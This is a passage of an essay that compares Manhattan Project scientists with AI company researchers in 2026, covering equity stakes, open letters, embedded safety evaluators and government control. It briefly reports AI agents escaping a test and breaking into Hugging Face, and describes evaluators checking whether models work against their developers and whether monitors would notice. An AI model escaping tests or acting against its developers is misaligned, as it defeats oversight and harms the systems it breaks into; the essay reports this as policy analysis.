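Few people at the Manhattan Project knew enough to object to it. The Georgia Review's *Hell and Reason* quotes a February 1943 letter to his parents from Charles Fisk, a teenage helper at the Met Lab: "I don't understand what the object of it is." Researchers at AI companies know what they are building, so the question of whether their employers have absorbed them applies to far more of them.

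They also have much more to gain from it. A physicist at Los Alamos did not become rich if the bomb worked. Many AI researchers own shares in their company, and Anthropic sold its shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026. A researcher who owns shares profits when the company grows, whatever he thought about growth when he joined. This gives him a reason to find arguments for speed convincing, and it could absorb him without anyone pressuring him. Coxon has pledged to donate his equity, which at least makes it harder to say that he kept a stake in the race he condemned.

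However, pay is a poor guide to sincerity. RAND gave Ellsberg a starting salary as high as any his father had ever earned, and his former adviser at Harvard accused him of selling out. Ellsberg replied that he would have done the work for nothing, and he probably meant it, although he was wrong about the missile gap.

AI researchers can also change jobs more easily than Manhattan Project scientists could. A wartime scientist who disliked Los Alamos could leave, as Condon did, but no other American employer was building atomic bombs. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer left Google DeepMind for OpenAI, and two days later the Nobel laureate John Jumper announced that he was going to Anthropic (Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026)). Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion in a deal to hire Shazeer and part of his company's team.

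This mobility makes it easy to leave a company but no easier to leave the industry. A researcher unhappy about safety can move to a rival, perhaps with a large bonus, and feel that he has acted on his conscience while doing the same work. In the table, his old company loses a few units and his new one gains them. Turner writes that he turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed. Coxon had already tried moving to a rival when he joined Anthropic earlier in the year.

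### The case for staying

Hubinger agrees with Coxon about the danger but has not left. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote in a post that NDTV quotes, and he puts the chance at more than 10 per cent over the next decade. He thinks Anthropic is doing its best but is not on course to solve the problem of controlling a superintelligent system.

Safety researchers who stay usually rely on two arguments. One is that you can't learn to make dangerous AI safe without working on it directly. NDTV's commentary compares AI to a spacecraft, which engineers can study on the ground but can't fully test without going to space. The other is that someone will build these systems anyway, so it is better for a careful company to build them first.

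The first argument is sound, but it justifies fewer jobs than people use it to defend. Bethe and York could judge claims about nuclear tests because they had worked on weapons, and an AI researcher who has never examined the newest models may miss how they fail. That is a reason to study dangerous systems, whereas Coxon's job was to help make systems more capable. A researcher may not need to be an employee to study them, either. OpenAI now works with outside testers and has begun to let evaluators work partly inside the company, and although they depend on its permission, so do its staff.

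The evidence for the second argument is stronger than its critics admit. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and suffered for it, whereas a less careful company would have accepted them. But OpenAI and Google accepted terms of their own, so Anthropic kept its principles and the military still got what it wanted. Careful companies also have accidents. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their models' break-ins about a week apart. And each new company founded on this argument has given the others another competitor to fear.

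NDTV's commentator predicts that companies will simply replace staff who quit over safety. If a company can easily replace a safety researcher, it loses little when she leaves, but it also gains little from having her rather than someone else. People often use the prediction as a reason to stay, and it is one only if her replacement would be as skilled but less willing to object. That is quite plausible, especially after a wave of resignations has removed the people most likely to object. In the invented company, each of the eighteen remaining objectors is worth more to their cause than any of the thirty was before.

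Turner asks in reply what such people have achieved. Hassabis told his biographer that he wanted to be "at the table" when safety issues came up. Turner notes that he was there for the Pentagon contract, which contained no binding concession to employees' concerns. He grants that Hassabis may have averted something worse, but thinks the terms were close to the worst he could have imagined. One contract does not prove that insiders never matter, and someone saving his influence for a greater danger might have chosen not to fight this contract. But influence does not last indefinitely. In August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman, and some of his staff wondered whether he would still have a say in the company's direction.

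## Lessons for AI researchers on petitions and advising those in power

Researchers who stay at an AI company can petition the people in charge or advise them. Szilard and Bohr tried both with the governments of their day and failed. Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis concluded from this that prestige, expertise, sound arguments and access to powerful people are not enough, and that to affect decisions reliably "you must yourself be the decision-maker".

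### Standing in science and standing in the state

*Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (Lerangis, Palladium, 2021) tells the history. Szilard won the respect of the leading physicists in 1920s Berlin by approaching them directly and showing how clever he was, and he expected Washington to work the same way. He sent a note with Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt, suggesting that the President appoint a go-between for the government and the physicists, a job that would have suited him. Roosevelt's administration instead set up a committee under a veteran bureaucrat, which authorised $6,000 and took months to pay it. An Army officer on the committee told Szilard that it took two wars to find out whether a weapon was any good, and that wars were won by morale, not weapons.

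Vannevar Bush did much better. When he wanted a new agency for wartime research in 1940, he first won over people in the military, Congress and the administration, including Roosevelt's closest adviser. He then needed less than ten minutes with the President. Critics complained that this was an end run around the established channels, and Bush later admitted that it was. Once in charge, he required everyone else to go through those channels. He told Lawrence, who was pressing him about fission, that he "was running the show". He also disregarded an unofficial copy of the British report on the bomb, and went to Roosevelt only when the official copy arrived months later.

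Lerangis thinks Bush succeeded because he understood the government and had an organised staff, whereas Szilard had neither advantage. But Bush also left policy to the generals and politicians, while Byrnes recalled that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking" had made an unfavourable impression. When Bush and Conant raised international control in 1944, they got little further than Bohr. So Bush's career shows how a scientist could get the bomb built, but doesn't show how one could have decided what to do with it.

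Most of the 1945 record fits the claim, but one earlier episode fits it less well. In the spring of 1940, the promised research money had not arrived, so Szilard drafted a letter for Einstein warning the White House that Szilard would publish a paper on how a chain reaction in uranium could work. He and Fermi soon got their money, according to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*. The money might have come anyway, but if the threat worked, Szilard influenced a decision that others made, because he could do something officials wanted to prevent. He lost this leverage when he joined a secret project under the Army.

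Bohr had some leverage of his own in 1944 but chose not to use it. Byers recounts that after Bohr's approaches to the two leaders failed, Einstein suggested that he and Bohr directly inform leading scientists in the main countries, but Bohr thought they should obey the wartime security rules.

The test ban is harder for Burja and Lerangis to explain. Bethe and the other White House advisers never had the power to decide, yet they helped two presidents who already wanted a treaty. Their influence could be called unreliable because they got only part of what they hoped for, but so could Stimson's and Eisenhower's, since neither man always got his way. If only an unopposed president counts as a decision-maker, the claim is true but of little use to a researcher. A weaker version is more useful: scientific standing gets a researcher a hearing, and what happens next depends on what the listener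 already wants and what the researcher could withhold.

### A petition and an open letter

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

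| | Szilard petition, July 1945 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Secret until the 1950s | Public from the first day |
| Route | Through Compton and the Army, in a sealed envelope | A website, the press and social media |
| Signatories | 70, all from one laboratory | 1,171 by the next day, from several rival companies |
| Demand | No use of the bomb unless Japan knew the detailed terms of surrender and refused them | Tools for slowing AI development, in case anyone needs them |
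| Timing | After officials had decided to use the bomb | Before any government had decided whether to slow AI |
| Response | Truman never saw it | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |

AI employees have not always felt able to speak so openly. The Hill reported that thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in 2024 that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies, and that six of them stayed anonymous. Most of the prominent signatories in 2026 gave their names and posts, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a count in which 9.8 per cent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and DeepMind had signed on the first day. These percentages are rough because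 the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

The timing was also much better than Szilard's. A week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'* adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in Washington to meet officials that week. It also reports that a 60-day deadline in President Trump's June executive order on AI expired on 1 August.

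Other people could respond to the letter because they could read it. Within about a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had published ideas for domestic regulation in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). Two researchers at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and several co-authors produced a longer list, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues). In 1945 no outsider could have drafted a plan for demonstrating the bomb, because no outsider knew it existed.

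Szilard and the organisers of the 2026 letter both chose wording that many people would sign, which made their requests easier for a government to satisfy. After Szilard softened his petition, the government could nearly satisfy it and still bomb Japan. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, objected that the 2026 letter's phrase "address emerging risks" could mean preventing another break-in or preventing human extinction. He remarked that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge was safe, the authorities would close it at once. Zvi replies that the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, since a blunter letter would have attracted fewer and less important signatories. He is probably right about the signatories, but a government could now pay for a few studies of how to verify an agreement and claim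 to have done what they asked.

They also asked one government to support an international effort, which recalls the Baruch Plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues which concludes that the Soviet Union rejected that plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Among the new proposals, Fist and colleagues want to extend the American lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less to copy or steal. These are good arguments to use in Washington, but Chinese officials can also read them and could see these proposals much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

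### What the companies' endorsement was worth

On one reading, the endorsement was the kind of success Szilard hoped for and never had. The people with the most to lose from a slowdown had asked the government to make one possible, and every employee who was privately worried now knew that hundreds of colleagues were too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly to establish this common knowledge. Some effects followed quickly. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down and promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The letter was only part of the reason, because the Hugging Face attack had also put pressure on both men.

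On the other reading, the companies gave up almost nothing by endorsing the letter. The signatories demanded nothing of their employers. OpenAI said that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, and Anthropic spoke of tools that would let society prepare. Neither company had to train a smaller model or delay a release. Endorsing the letter could even benefit a company by making it look responsible while it waited for a government that might never act.

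The companies might have kept racing whether or not they wanted a joint slowdown, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company values a joint slowdown with its rival at 3, a race between them at 1, racing while the rival slows at 4, and slowing alone at 0. It does better by racing whatever the rival does, even though it would prefer a joint slowdown to a race. A second company values a race at 3 and a joint slowdown at 1, with the other values unchanged, so it races too. An observer could tell the two apart only if someone offered an agreement that bound both sides, because the first company would gain 2 by accepting and the second would lose 2.

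This is why ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) is less damning than its title suggests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. Amodei called for a slower industry during METR's research, but either kind of company would have produced that result.

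Three kinds of later conduct would be better evidence. The first is how the companies treat a specific bill or treaty that would limit them. A company that endorsed the letter for show could find a fault in every draft, as opponents of a test ban did in the 1950s. The second is whether the companies promise to slow down by a stated amount if named rivals do the same and outsiders can check. A company would lose little by making this promise if its rivals refused, so competition is a poor excuse for not making it. Antitrust law might be a better excuse, since an OpenAI employee who signed the letter warned that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust problems. The third is whether the companies respond to that problem by asking Congress for an exemption.

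Finally, they could make sacrifices that competition does not excuse them from making. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, which shows that a company can stop on its own, but it was dealing with a failure in its own systems and not trying to set a pace for the industry. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers, and METR published a finding that was awkward for the company while it was preparing to sell shares. But Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the company had "redacted a lot" from what METR's readers saw, and said that explaining what was driving the speed-up would help others go faster. This is a reasonable argument, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets.

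The White House has so far offered something different from what the signatories wanted. In September it agreed a voluntary accord with six technology companies that covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). None of these three measures is a tool for slowing the whole industry.

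### Who controls the advisers

The Scientific Panel had direct access to the Secretary of War in 1945 but little control over its own position. Researchers who advise on AI today work under several different arrangements.

| Advisers | Who sets the question | Who may publish | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel, 1945 | The Interim Committee, though the panel also volunteered advice | The government | The government |
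| Researchers in government AI institutes | Ministers or agency heads | The institute, as far as its government and its agreements with companies allow | The government, as their employer |
| METR's team at Anthropic | METR and Anthropic, within a broad brief on risk | METR, but Anthropic can require some redactions | METR employs them, but Anthropic controls their access |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI and each assessor, by agreement | The assessor, with limits that vary | OpenAI controls their access and often approves team members |
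| Auditors under the White House accord | Presumably the company and its auditor | Depends on their agreement | Presumably the company that chose them |

Researchers in government institutes most resemble the panel, because the state employs them. Their governments can also change the institutes' focus. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and a few months later the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Unlike the panel, these researchers study a technology their government does not own, and they depend largely on companies' cooperation to see models before release. Fist and colleagues want the American government to get better at understanding automated AI research, which would let its researchers rely less on what companies choose to show them.

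Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that METR will publish its results and that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Six METR staff now have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), adds that the company cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. How much the power to require redactions differs from a veto in practice will depend on how often Anthropic uses it.

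OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, and many AI safety researchers think the agreements fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

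Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR will have a narrower scope than it proposed. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four organisations good choices, but notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. So a company can count the same assessors as both embedded evaluators and the accord's auditors, then judge itself by whichever promise is easier to keep.

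Apollo's agreement still improves on the panel's position. In 1945 nobody outside the government could learn that the panel had given any advice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

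The question also assigns the burden of proof better. The panel approved the attack because it could not think of a good enough alternative. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that tough testing does not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that monitors would notice the reasoning behind it. Any claim Apollo cannot confirm will count against OpenAI.

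But none of the four claims is about whether OpenAI should train a more capable model next year. An evaluator who thinks the whole plan is a mistake would have to volunteer that view, as the panel did with its advice on diplomacy. It would help if the agreement already gave the evaluator the right to do so.

Lack of time also limits advisers. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days in total at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents often missed key details or got things wrong. Apollo's six people will have four months.

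Removal is less of a threat to these advisers than it was to Oppenheimer. If Anthropic ended METR's access, the six evaluators would keep their jobs and could say publicly what had happened. METR also works with OpenAI, so it can compare the two companies and does not rely on either alone, whereas the panel had only one government to advise. Still, an organisation that needs access for its work has a reason to avoid offending the companies that grant it, even if it takes no money from them. OpenAI has a new reason to be careful about what assessors publish, because California sued it in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

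### Company heads and presidents

The main difference between 1945 and 2026 is that the state owned the bomb. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the American president, who alone can order a nuclear attack, with the heads of AI companies, whose individual decisions could eventually harm millions of people. But she notes that, unlike a nuclear attack, an AI model does harm later, when other people misuse it, and that nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, also lists the leading role of private industry among the main differences, along with the speed of AI and the difficulty of monitoring software.

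This changes what a petition can do. Szilard's colleagues had to get a message to a president they had never met, but hundreds of the 2026 signatories worked at the same company as someone who decides when to release a model, and some make such decisions themselves. Palladium asks whether Szilard, had he been able to found his own organisation to build the bomb, would have kept control of it or just lost a bigger fight. The founders of Anthropic came close to trying this with AI. They became decision-makers, as Burja and Lerangis would advise, and gained control over their own models. But they did not gain control over the race, and in July 2026 several of them signed a letter explaining that no company could realistically slow down alone.

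These chief executives may overstate how much competition constrains them, since that belief is convenient for them. Even so, their position suggests that researchers need to address different demands to different people. A company head can give evaluators more access or delay a release, but only governments can enforce a slowdown on everyone.

### If the government ran the project

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. Gibbons also quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. If the government took over the most advanced work, researchers would be in much the same position as the scientists of 1945.

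AI researchers on a classified government project would need security clearances, which officials could withdraw. An open letter like the one of July 2026 would be hard to organise, because even a list of who worked on the project might be secret. Evaluators could publish only what the government declassified, and a researcher who resigned could not take the same skills to an American rival, as AI researchers now often do. The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians* reports that Szilard and other pioneers soon lost control and influence after they entered the Army's chain of command. AI researchers should therefore settle any conditions before such a project starts, while the government still has to recruit them, as the Los Alamos scientists did to avoid military rank.

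A government project would also have an advantage for someone who wants a slowdown, because American companies would no longer be racing one another and one president could stop the work or bargain with China about it. Whether that is better depends largely on who is president and what he wants, as it did in 1945.

A government can reduce companies' independence without owning them. When the Pentagon pressed AI companies over military use early in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter. They argued that officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI and Google signed agreements with the Pentagon anyway. A government that can win such concessions as a customer already has some of the power over AI that it had over the bomb.

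### Does the comparison mislead?

Many critics think the nuclear analogy does more harm than good. Hatz summarises their reasons: AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, it is digital and hard to detect, private firms develop it, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. The analogy can also distort policy by making a race with China sound like a race with Hitler. Gibbons thinks the comparison usefully draws attention to the danger of leaving huge decisions to one person, but according to her article's subtitle, nuclear analogies are "steering AI policy off course".

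Hatz replies that the differences can make a comparison useful, because they can explain why a method that worked for uranium might fail for software. Nuclear history also shows that governments once seriously considered radical ideas such as international ownership of a technology. She concedes that a single historical case cannot show what would have happened otherwise, and that its lessons call for caution.

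The critics are right about much of arms control. Inspectors can't count AI models as they count missiles, and advisers who copied the 1963 treaty would be solving the wrong problem. The critics' objections have less force against lessons about petitions and advice, because those lessons concern how people in authority treat experts who disagree with them, and a committee can ask experts a narrow question about software as easily as about a bomb.

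The history may, however, make AI researchers too pessimistic on one point. Szilard's petition came too late, and nobody could undo the bombing. AI companies release new models every few months, and most release decisions are still to come. An evaluator who fails to delay one model can present better evidence before the next release, if the company still lets her evaluate its models.
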